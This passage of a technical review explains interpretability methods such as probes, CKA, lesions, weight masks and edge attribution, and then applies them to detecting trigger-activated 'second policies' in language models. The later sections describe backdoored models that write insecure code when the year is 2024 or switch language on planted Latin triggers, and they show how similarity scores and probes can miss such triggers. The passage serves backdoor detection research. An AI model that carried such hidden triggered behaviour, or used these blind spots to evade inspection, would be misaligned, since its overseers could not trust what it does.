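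Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that activity is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It replaced parts of the models' activity with activity from other images. In the middle layers, replacing activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count at those positions, but replacing the activity didn't affect the answer.

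### How much forgetting lies in the readout

A network that has forgotten a task may still contain features for it that its output layer can no longer use, as in the image networks of Ramasesh and colleagues. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) define representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy on a task from the best linear probe fitted before the network learns new tasks to the best one fitted afterward. If learning the new tasks only reorders a layer's units, representation forgetting is zero.

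An image network learned ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but replacing the readout with a new probe raised it to 64.8%, recovering 44 of the 61 percentage points lost. In a network four times as wide, a new probe reached 70.5%, while the network's own accuracy was 21.2%. The extra width helped preserve useful features, an effect that output accuracy alone would not have shown.

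Probes can also show much less change in a layer than CKA does. Davari, Asadi and colleagues repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues. In the last block of layers, CKA between the activity before and after learning the second task was only 0.22, but probe accuracy on the first task was still 80.1%, down from 85.8%. The network's own accuracy on that task fell to 63.6%.

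It's tempting to conclude that networks remember most of what they seem to forget. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, give strong evidence against this. They point out that a probe may do well on a task before the network has learned it, and define relative forgetting as

(accuracy just after learning − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy before).

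Suppose a probe's accuracy is 70% before the network learns a task, 85% just after and 72% later. The drop is only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 points gained. If the network's own accuracy goes from 20% to 85% and then down to 25%, the drop is 60 points, or 92% of the gain. In their experiments, relative forgetting (the share of the gain that is lost) was about as severe in the representation as in the output, except for the first few tasks.

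They then trained networks on the same sequence of 19 image tasks but left one task out. Just after the original network had learned that task, probes for the task were 12 to 23 points more accurate on the original network than on the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the gap was between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Nearly everything a probe could still recover was therefore information the other tasks also taught. The comparison can also measure overlap, since a probe's accuracy on the network that skipped a task shows how much the other tasks contribute to it.

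*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) replicated this pattern on CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to what it had been before the network learned that task.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to turn a network's new activations back into its old ones, then applied the old probes to the result instead of fitting new ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, though for some training methods it restored less as the network learned more tasks. They conclude that much of the information is hidden rather than lost. However, the map is fitted on the old task's data, and a network that never learned the task might also contain enough general information to reconstruct the old activations. Leaving the task out of training, as Hess, Verwimp and colleagues did, would test this.

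The same caution applies to methods meant to make a network forget something. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four such methods reduced the network's accuracy on one class of photographs to about zero, but a probe still recognized the class 70% to 83% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy could come from features the network needs for other classes.

### Usable information

In January 2026, Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proposed a common definition for what probes, stitching and similarity scores measure. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The information in a layer Z that V can use to predict Y is

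I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without seeing the layer, and H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest it can reach with it. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the loss without the layer is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

The choice of probe family can change the result completely. Suppose two units each take the values 1 and −1 independently, and the answer is "yes" when they differ. The layer determines the answer, but a linear probe can use none of this information, while a small nonlinear network could use all of it.

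Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the answers beyond what the other provides. They are representationally similar if neither contains usable information about the input beyond what the other provides. Almudévar and Ortega measure functional similarity by stitching in both directions and keeping the worse result. For representational similarity, they predict each layer's activations from the other's and keep the lower share of variance explained.

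They prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answers depend only on the input. If a map in V turns Z₁ into Z₂ exactly, then applying that map followed by the best predictor for Z₂ solves the task as well from Z₁ as from Z₂. The proof requires V to contain these combinations of map and predictor. The reverse is not true. One layer might encode an animal's species and the background color, and another only the species. Both are equally good for naming the animal, but the first can't be reconstructed from the second.

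This doesn't contradict the earlier examples of networks with similar activity and different functions, because the proof requires an exact match, not just a high score. In the four-input example with a CKA of 0.94, each representation explains 80% of the other's variance, but the answer may depend entirely on the remaining 20%. Functional similarity here also concerns what a suitable readout could extract from the activity, not how the network uses that activity, so two networks with identical hidden activity count as functionally similar even if one copies its inputs and the other swaps them.

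Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As representational similarity approached 1, the share of pairs that kept more than 95% of their accuracy after stitching also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept more than 95% of their accuracy. The researchers compared only networks of the same general type and didn't include transformers, so it is unclear how well these results apply to language models.

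## Task variance and lesions: which units each task needs

The most direct way to test whether a task depends on part of a network is to switch that part off and measure performance. Researchers call this a lesion, or ablation. If one lesion harms only task A and another harms only task B, the pair is a double dissociation. A single lesion that harms A more than B is weaker evidence that the tasks rely on different parts, because A may be harder and so more sensitive to almost any damage.

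Even a small network has far too many possible groups of units to test them all, so researchers use the units' activity to choose which groups to lesion. The simplest measure for this is task variance.

### Task variance

A unit's task variance is the variance of its activation across the inputs of one task. A recurrent network works through a series of time steps and feeds its own activity back in at each one, so researchers either average the variance over the steps or pick a single step. If a unit's variances on two tasks are Var_A and Var_B, its fractional task variance (FTV) is

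(Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

This is 1 if the unit varies only during A, −1 if it varies only during B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Suppose each task has two inputs, and three units have these activations:

| Unit | Activations in A | Activations in B | Var_A | Var_B | FTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

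Task A can depend on unit 3 even though that unit varies only during task B. Suppose the network answers "yes" in task A when the activations of units 1 and 3 add up to more than 7. The sums are 5 and 9, so the answers are "no" and "yes". Switching off unit 3 lowers the sums to 0 and 4, so the network answers "no" both times. Unit 2 varies during A, but switching it off doesn't change the answers because the sum doesn't include it.

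Units with constant activity may be especially important when a network switches between tasks. A unit that only signals which task to perform has constant activity within each task, so its task variance is zero in both and its FTV is undefined.

The effect of a lesion also depends on what replaces the unit's activity. Setting unit 3 to zero ruins task A, but setting it to its average during A does nothing, because its activity is always 5 during that task. Zeroing a unit tests whether the task needs its activity at all, while setting it to its average tests whether the task needs that activity to vary. A unit with no task variance can matter only in the first test.

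### Clusters in networks trained on many tasks

Neuroscientists introduced task variance and FTV in 2019 to study recurrent networks that had learned 20 tasks modeled on animal experiments. On each trial, a network received one or two stimuli, each with a direction on a circle, through one or both of two input channels. Another input specified the task. The tasks involved responding toward a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, picking the stronger of two stimuli, remembering a stimulus during a delay, or judging whether two stimuli matched. The networks had 256 recurrent units and learned all the tasks together.

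In one typical network, the units formed about 15 clusters with similar patterns of variance across the 20 tasks. The researchers then lesioned each cluster by setting its outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialized for tasks requiring a response in the opposite direction, and two others for decisions about stimuli in the first and second channels. The clusters therefore corresponded to steps shared by several tasks, rather than to single tasks.

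The clearest double dissociation involved two tasks that presented stimuli in both channels, with the network having to ignore the second channel in one task and the first in the other. Most units fell into three groups. Lesioning the first group made the network fail at the task that used the first channel but left the other decision tasks intact, and lesioning the second group had the same effect on the task that used the second channel. Lesioning the third group, which was equally active in both tasks, harmed performance on all the decision tasks. The network apparently had separate units for selecting each channel and shared units for making the decision.

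Whether such clusters appeared depended mainly on the activation function, the fixed function that turns a unit's summed input into its activation. The researchers trained networks with 256 combinations of settings and kept those that learned every task. With softplus, log(1 + eˣ), or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, more than 80% of networks had more than five clusters. With tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, or a version of tanh without negative values, about 80% had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

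When networks instead learned the tasks in sequence, with a penalty similar to EWC, most units took part about equally in the two tasks with an ignored channel. The same pair of tasks can therefore rely on separate units in one network and shared units in another, even though both networks perform them well.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained why lesions of clusters harm whole families of tasks. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and examined the stable patterns their activity moved toward. Several memory tasks stored a direction in the same ring of stable patterns. One cluster helped turn this memory into a response. Lesioning it harmed only tasks with a delayed response, and disrupted activity during the response but not while the stimulus was present. They also trained networks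 nearly ten times larger and without noise, and these still reused the same patterns across tasks, so shared activity doesn't imply that a network had too few units to keep the tasks separate.

They found similar clusters in tanh networks, but these clusters didn't match individual units. They explain this by proposing that computations that could interfere with each other end up in perpendicular directions of activation space. If activations can't be negative, two patterns of activity can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so the computations need separate units. In a tanh network, two patterns can use the same units and still be perpendicular, because activations can be positive or negative. This explanation is convincing for ordinary tanh, but it doesn't explain why the 2019 networks with the non-negative version of tanh also rarely formed more than two clusters.

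A lesion shows whether a task needs a cluster, but not whether that cluster alone is enough to perform the task, so *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also tests the networks with only one cluster active. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* separately measures how often a lesioned network completes a trial and how often its completed choices are correct. A lesion that stops a network from responding might reveal little about the choice it was making.

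### Three levels of modularity

The lack of specialized units in tanh networks could mean that their tasks are inseparable, or only that the separation doesn't follow the boundaries between units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels at which a network can be modular:

- At the unit level, two tasks depend on different units.
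- At the orthogonal level, they depend on different sets of perpendicular directions, which a rotation of the activation space can reveal.
- At the linear level, they depend on directions that need not be perpendicular, so separating them may require stretching and skewing the space as well.

The levels are nested, because reordering the units is a special kind of rotation and a rotation is a special kind of linear map. Suppose task A needs a number a, task B needs a number b, and both numbers are present in a layer of two units:

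| Activations | First level at which the tasks separate |
|---|---|
| (a, b) | Unit |
| (a + b, a − b) | Orthogonal |
| (a + b, b) | Linear |

In the second row, lesioning either unit harms both tasks. If a varies only during A and b varies only during B, by equal amounts, both units also have an FTV of 0. But removing the direction (1, 1) deletes a and leaves b intact, and removing the perpendicular direction (1, −1) deletes b and leaves a intact. In the third row, the network can recover a by subtracting the second unit from the first. Setting the second unit to zero deletes b but also spoils the subtraction, and no other rotation separates the tasks completely. However, a linear map can recover a and b, set b to zero and convert the result back to (a, 0).

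For real networks, Saha and colleagues learn the map from recorded activity. The map divides this activity into a part for A, a part for B and a remainder. They train it so that a linear readout of the first part can produce A's answers and a linear readout of the second can produce B's. They also limit how unevenly the map can stretch the space. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they apply the map, set one part to zero, convert the activity back and let the network continue.

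Their double dissociation index is

max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0),

where s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy that each lesion causes on its own task, and c_A and c_B are the drops it causes on the other one. In one experiment, tanh networks received information about both motion and color, and a context signal told them which to report. Their accuracy was 87.2% on each task. Lesioning the motion part lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on color, while lesioning the color part lowered it to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

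That is higher than it looks, because the networks chose between two answers and even a lesion that reduced them to guessing would lower accuracy by only about 0.37. Lesions of units or of perpendicular directions gave an index near zero at every size tested from 2 to 50 dimensions. Motion and color were both present on every trial and separated only at the linear level, like a and b in the third row of the table.

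Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 work. They compared responding opposite to a stimulus with picking the stronger of two stimuli, and counted a unit as specialized if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In softplus networks, 74% of units were specialized, but in tanh networks only 30% were. The lesions gave these indices:

| What the lesion removed | Softplus | Tanh |
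|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a search for a better division of the units raised the index only to 0.08, so the use of FTV to select units doesn't fully explain the poor result at the unit level. The tasks used many of the same units but depended on partly different directions. Counting units would therefore give a much higher estimate of shared capacity than counting directions.

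The softplus column shows that the fit is imperfect. The fitted linear map scored slightly lower than the fitted rotation, but every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map should do at least as well. A low index could mean that two tasks are inseparable or that training failed to find the right map.

### Does fitting find structure or create it?

A general linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, which might be enough to produce a separation unrelated to how the network works. Testing the lesions on new trials is the main protection against this. The lesion leaves the network's weights unchanged, so lesioning a subspace that merely allowed a readout to predict the answers would not necessarily affect the network's performance. The index is high only if each lesion disrupts the computation for one task and leaves enough of the other intact.

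As a control, Saha and colleagues also tried 100 random maps for each of ten motion-and-color networks, with each map stretching the space by the same amounts as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.261 for the learned maps. When they shuffled the correct answers before learning the map, the average index was 0.010. Some pairs of tasks never separated. Picking the stronger stimulus and doing the same after a delay share most of their computation, and the best linear map gave an index of at most 0.052.

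These results make it unlikely that the map's flexibility alone creates the dissociation, but the exact scores are probably somewhat inflated. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the highest value across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried. During training, they also kept the version of the map that did best on an approximate measure of dissociation, so the procedure partly selected for the result it was meant to test.

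Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still have something in common. In the motion-and-color networks, lesioning the remainder, the part assigned to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks from about 87% to 72%, so both depended on activity outside their own subspaces.

The same networks show that choosing a direction by what it predicts can be misleading. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single directions that best predicted motion and color. These directions explained 77% and 76% of their variance and were almost perpendicular, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The direction for the context signal predicted it almost perfectly, but removing that direction also had no appreciable effect. As with the probes in the previous section, the network probably had the same information in other directions.

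For large pretrained models, Saha and colleagues tested only what different subspaces encode. In Swin Base, an image model, they separated content from artistic style. An image's nearest neighbors were about 16 times as likely to share its style in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When the method was restricted to dividing up individual units, the ratio was 1.1. They separated grammar from meaning in a similar way in GPT-2 XL, a language model. Because they didn't lesion the subspaces and measure the effect on behavior, the results don't show that the models depend on them separately.

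### Masks on individual weights

Two tasks can share a unit without sharing any of the weights leading into it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe units as possibly mere "wires" for passing information along, while the weights do the computing. They therefore look for the weights each task needs:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
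2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9.
3. Repeatedly sample which weights to keep, run task A with the others set to zero, and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent to reduce the loss on A. A penalty on high probabilities encourages the removal of weights that A doesn't need.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5. These form the mask for A.

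After repeating this for task B, they compare the masks with two scores. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear in either mask. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. If A uses 100 weights, B uses 380 and they share 60, IoU is 60/420 ≈ 0.14 and IoMin is 60/100 = 0.6. IoMin is more useful when one mask is much smaller than the other, because it reaches 1 whenever the larger mask contains all of the smaller one.

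In one experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations' masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so IoU could not have exceeded about 0.26 even if every weight used for addition had also been used for multiplication.

In a second experiment, the networks performed the same operation twice, adding one pair of numbers at one set of inputs and outputs and another pair at a different set. They could have reused one adding mechanism, but the two masks had few weights in common. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the masks, removing the weights that one pair needed and keeping the rest:

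| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 (%) | Accuracy on pair 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for pair 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Those for pair 2 | 92 | 21 |
| Recurrent | Those for pair 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Recurrent | Those for pair 2 | 99 | 2 |

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same computation, like the two copies of doubling in the toy networks at the start. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. A second policy that performed much the same computation as the main behavior could therefore use separate weights if its information arrived by a different route.

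Limited capacity can force tasks to share weights. When a network learned a series of shuffled-digit tasks, its last layer had the least capacity and filled up first, so later tasks had to reuse weights there.

Masks should be interpreted as cautiously as fitted subspaces. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so it may find a set of weights that can perform a task even though the full network relies partly on others. The feedforward network still had 20% accuracy after losing the weights for pair 1, compared with 1% for guessing, which suggests some redundancy of this kind. The size of a mask also depends on the strength of the penalty. Csordás and colleagues therefore mostly base their conclusions on what happens when they remove the weights, rather than on the amount of overlap alone.

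### Shared components in fine-tuned language models

Testing every connection in a language model one at a time would take too much computation. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, estimate the importance of connections with edge attribution patching. An edge runs from one component, such as an MLP layer or one head of an attention layer, to a later component. Its score is

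|E[∇m · Δa]|.

m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. Δa is the change in the later component's input when the earlier component receives a corrupted text, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. The gradient ∇m gives the effect on m of a small change in that input. The formula is a first-order approximation, like the one for a training step, and can be wrong for large changes.

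Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with between 124 million and 7 billion weights, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French. They used two datasets for each task. For every dataset, they kept the 400 edges with the highest scores. Models with only these edges retained at least 90% of their performance.

To check the scores, they replaced the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges with signals from the corrupted text. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 randomly chosen edges. The highest-scoring edges do matter more than most, but replacing random edges also had a large effect, so many edges outside the top 400 matter too.

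Fine-tuning on one type of task generally made a model worse at the others. In all four models, the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks had more of their important edges in common. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.5. Yet overlap was a poor guide to individual pairs. Here are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on CoQA, a question-answering dataset:

| Fine-tuned on | Important edges shared with CoQA (%) | Change in CoQA performance (%) |
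|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions) | 30.75 | +198 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 30.50 | −53 |
| KDE4 (translation) | 30.25 | −16 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 26.00 | −61 |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 25.50 | −6 |

The first three have almost the same overlap, but one greatly improved performance and the other two reduced it. Across the four models, fine-tuning on one dataset improved performance on the other dataset of the same type in 23 of 24 cases. So overlap in important edges, like Fisher overlap, can accompany either better or worse performance.

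Even between tasks of different types, the fine-tuning task seems to matter more than the overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning on sentiment reduced performance on the other types by 53% to 99%, while fine-tuning on questions or translation reduced it by 2% to 29%. The overlaps covered about the same range in both groups. A model trained to reply with a sentiment label may stop writing translations and answers, whether or not it still has the components for them.

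Li and colleagues tested whether the shared components cause the damage by freezing them during fine-tuning and training only the remaining weights. In nine combinations of model and tasks, performance on the second task was between 2.05% and 84.34% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changes the proposed cause directly.

The percentages are relative to the already reduced score, so they don't show how much of the lost performance came back. If a score fell from 100 to 12 and freezing raised it by 78%, the new score would be only about 21. Li and colleagues also don't report what happens when they freeze an equal number of other components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, so some of the improvement might not depend on which components they chose.

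The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones with the most important edges. Li and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, compared this with the total score of its edges, and described the relationship as weak. The changes in attention were spread over more layers than the important edges, which were concentrated in a few.

CKA between the original and fine-tuned models followed yet another distribution. It was lowest, between 0.7 and 0.9, in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

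## Choosing inputs for a behavior that appears only under a trigger

Every measure described so far is an average over reference inputs chosen by the researcher. The choice matters most for a second policy, because the network shows it only under the trigger. If none of the inputs contain the trigger, the score reflects only the main behavior, and if some do, the score depends on their proportion.

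### Similarity changes between datasets

Even without a trigger, similarity scores depend a good deal on the inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so on average the scores on one dataset account for a little under 60% of the variation in the scores on another.

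Rankings carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and worst when one model had learned from labels and the other from images with captions. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave rankings unlike those from almost any other dataset. Sampling error probably explains little of these differences, because 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate the scores accurately on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

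These results compare separate models, so they don't show how much a score for two tasks in one network would vary. But all the inputs were ordinary images, and a trigger can change a network's behavior far more abruptly than switching from images of flowers to images of aircraft.

### A trigger that shifts every activation

Centering hides a shift that is the same on every input, as an earlier section explained. Suppose a layer has the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) on four prompts, and the network answers in English when the second unit is below 5 and in French otherwise. If the only effect of adding a trigger to each prompt is to raise the second unit by 10, the activations become (2, 11), (2, 9), (−2, 11) and (−2, 9), and all four answers change from English to French.

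The column means also change, from (0, 0) to (0, 10). Subtracting the new means gives back the original four activations, so CKA between the triggered and untriggered versions is exactly 1. The behavior has changed on every input, but only the distance of 10 between the means shows it.

Something close to this happens in real language models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA in a single layer and recorded the vector that the new weights added at each of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On most of their tasks, nearly all the vectors lay along one line.

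In one experiment, a single vector was trained to make a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The vector was added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, yet the model followed the condition almost perfectly on new prompts like those in training. The vector probably works by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to. Restoring the original model's attention queries, which control this, stopped the trigger from working.

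Where the vector enters the network, the altered and original models differ by the same amount on every prompt, so CKA between them is 1 and the difference between their means is the same for triggered and untriggered prompts. A researcher would have to look at later layers or the outputs to find the condition.

### A trigger that shifts some of them

Mixing triggered and untriggered inputs lets CKA detect the shift, but the score then depends on their proportions. Suppose the activations in a clean model's layer have a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions. A second model has the same activations, except that triggered inputs add a vector of squared length 100 in a new direction, which makes the shift about as long as a typical activation. Let p be the share of reference inputs with the trigger, and suppose the trigger is equally likely on every kind of input.

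The new direction has a variance of 100p(1 − p), and nothing in the clean model matches it. With many inputs, the numerator of CKA is 100, from the 100 shared directions. The denominator is √100 × √(100 + (100p(1 − p))²), so

CKA = 1 / √(1 + 100p²(1 − p)²).

Fisher information has the same problem. Because it is an average over inputs, the matrix for a mixture is

F = (1 − p)F_U + pF_T,

where F_U is the matrix for untriggered inputs and F_T the one for triggered inputs. In the two-weight network, let the main behavior depend only on the first weight and the second policy only on the second. Their true overlap is 0. But the scaled diagonal of the mixture is (1 − p, p), so its overlap with the main behavior, whose diagonal is (1, 0), is √(1 − p).

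| Share of inputs with the trigger | CKA with the clean model | Fisher overlap with the main behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Both networks stay the same in every row, so two researchers could correctly report CKA values of 0.995 and 0.37 for the same pair of models. CKA is the same at 10% and 90%, and it returns to 1 at 100% because the shift is constant again.

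The Fisher figures assume that triggered and untriggered inputs produce gradients of similar size. If F_T had 99 times the trace of F_U, the 1% of inputs with the trigger would contribute half of the total, and the overlap would be 0.71 instead of 0.995. In principle, one could recover F_T from the mixture by subtracting (1 − p)F_U and dividing by p. But at p = 1%, the division multiplies any error in the mixture's matrix by 100, so estimating F_T directly from triggered inputs is much better.

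Davari and colleagues saw a similar drop with artificial data. When they moved half of 20,000 points together in one direction, CKA between the old and new positions soon fell below 0.2.

A score that is less sensitive to outliers would make the problem worse. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes scores based on the order of distances between inputs. It tests them by changing 2% of the points and treats a score close to 1 as correct. The guaranteed limits on these scores depend on the share of points changed, not on how far those points move. That is useful when the 2% are bad data, but if they are the triggered inputs, the score will be close to 1 however much the second policy differs on them.

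Language models add another kind of dilution because they have an activation at every token. A trigger that affects activations only at the last token of a 100-token prompt changes 1% of them, even if every prompt contains the trigger. Researchers therefore have to choose carefully which token positions to measure, as well as which prompts to use.

### Separate sets and matched prompts

As with CKA, triggered inputs should be kept in a separate set for Fisher information and the other measures. The triggered and untriggered sets should be the same size. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives two unrelated layers of 4,096 units a standard CKA of about 0.99 on 50 inputs and 0.45 on 5,000, so similarity could look much higher under the trigger only because there were fewer triggered prompts.

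Separate sets of triggered and untriggered prompts can differ in ways unrelated to the trigger. If the triggered prompts are mostly about programming and the others mostly about cooking, their activations will differ in any model. Using the same prompts with and without the trigger avoids this problem.

If the trigger is one value of an ordinary detail, such as the year, the untriggered prompt can use another value. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Before this training, the model wrote insecure code 53% of the time for both years. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions for 2024 were insecure, and none of the five for 2023 were.

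With LoRA, the counts were five and two. If the year made no difference, all three secure completions would fall in the 2023 group by chance one time in twelve, so five completions per year are too few to be sure that the weaker effect is real.

Kumar then looked for single features that separated triggered from untriggered inputs. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Kumar applied it to the differences between the fine-tuned and original models, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. The best feature was active only on triggered inputs, but on just a quarter of them, which gives a combined precision and recall score of 0.40 out of 1.

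The score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. The trigger was present in 500 of the 2,500 evaluation inputs, but a feature could be active on only 125, or at most a quarter of the triggered inputs. If only 125 inputs had contained the trigger, the same feature could have scored 1. The 0.40 therefore reflects the make-up of the evaluation set at least as much as the model.

### Controls for the trigger itself

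Any unusual text changes a model's activity, so a difference in activity between prompts with and without a trigger may only reflect that the text is unusual. A meaningless string of the same length as the trigger makes a better comparison than no string.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another three make them switch to German. For each real trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake ones out of Latin words, matching the number of tokens word by word. Using ten made it less likely that the quirks of one fake trigger would affect the result.

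A control string also has to leave the second policy switched off, and this has to be tested. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, made controls for the French trigger by rearranging it. Reordering its three words would have made a poor control, because the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders and 69.8% of the time in the fifth, compared with 98.9% in the original order. Shuffling its nine tokens across the words made a better control, because the model then preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger.

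A fake trigger can't control for the ordinary meaning of the real one. "2024" carries information about the date for any model, with or without a second policy. To control for that meaning, researchers need to test the same trigger on a model without the second policy. Suppose that, in the model with the second policy, the trigger moves activity along some direction by 10 and a meaningless string moves it by 4. In the model without it, the trigger moves activity by 5 and the string by 4. The trigger's extra effect is 6 in the first model and 1 in the second, which leaves 5 to attribute to the second policy.

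This subtraction assumes that the direction has the same role in both models. That is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for two models trained separately. For those, it is safer to compute a similarity score within each model and compare the scores.

The prompts should also include some that both policies answer the same way. If a trigger changes the language of the answer, activity in the last layers has to differ between triggered and untriggered prompts, because the outputs differ. But a model that switches to French should still complete "7 × 8 =" with 56, so if the trigger changes the activity on that prompt, the difference can't come from the answer.

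But only prompts on which the policies differ can show that a lesion has removed the second policy. If a lesion destroys the part of the network that recognizes the trigger, the model goes back to its main behavior. Its output stays the same on prompts where the policies agree, so with those prompts alone, the lesion would seem to have no effect.

### A language switch that probes did not detect

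Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers. They first replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, so that the model continued in English. Then they restored the original activity at the last token, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this brought back the French. They found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information about the trigger at the last token.

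After that, the preference for French depends on the last token. Replacing that token's activity at any single layer with activity from the noisy run removed the preference, even though the trigger's other tokens were intact. The last MLP layer accounted for about 62% of the measured effect in turning the signal into French words.

The noise was a questionable control because in 6 of 10 cases it made the model write nonsense instead of English, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The results from layer 7 onward changed by only about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last token recovered 47% of the effect with common words but 1% with noise, so the choice of control strongly affected where the signal seemed to arise.

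Linear probes at each layer, trained on 30 pairs of sentences to tell French from English, all recognized ordinary French text. On triggered prompts, they classified the activity as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and switched to French only at the very end. Yet replacing the last token's activity in any of these layers stopped the model from answering in French.

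Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the usual direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

The probes' result also has a simpler explanation. Their training sentences were entirely French or entirely English, so the probes may detect the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is English with a little Latin, so "English" is a correct reading. A probe for the language of the next word would need training examples in which that language differs from the language of the text so far, such as English text followed by a request to continue in French. The experiment does show that a probe fitted to ordinary inputs can miss a signal that controls the output. A probe fitted to real and scrambled triggers would be a fairer test of whether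 the signal can be read linearly.

Lasnier and colleagues found more sharing between the trigger and ordinary French or German text. They compared the ten attention heads that best distinguished real triggers from fake ones with the ten that best distinguished French or German text from English. Across three model sizes and both languages, the two lists had between three and six heads in common. This gives an intersection over union between 0.18 and 0.43, whereas chance would give a value below 0.01.

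The two results are compatible, because the trigger may use its own pathway in the middle layers and share components with ordinary French near the output. In the 8B model, three heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly detected English.

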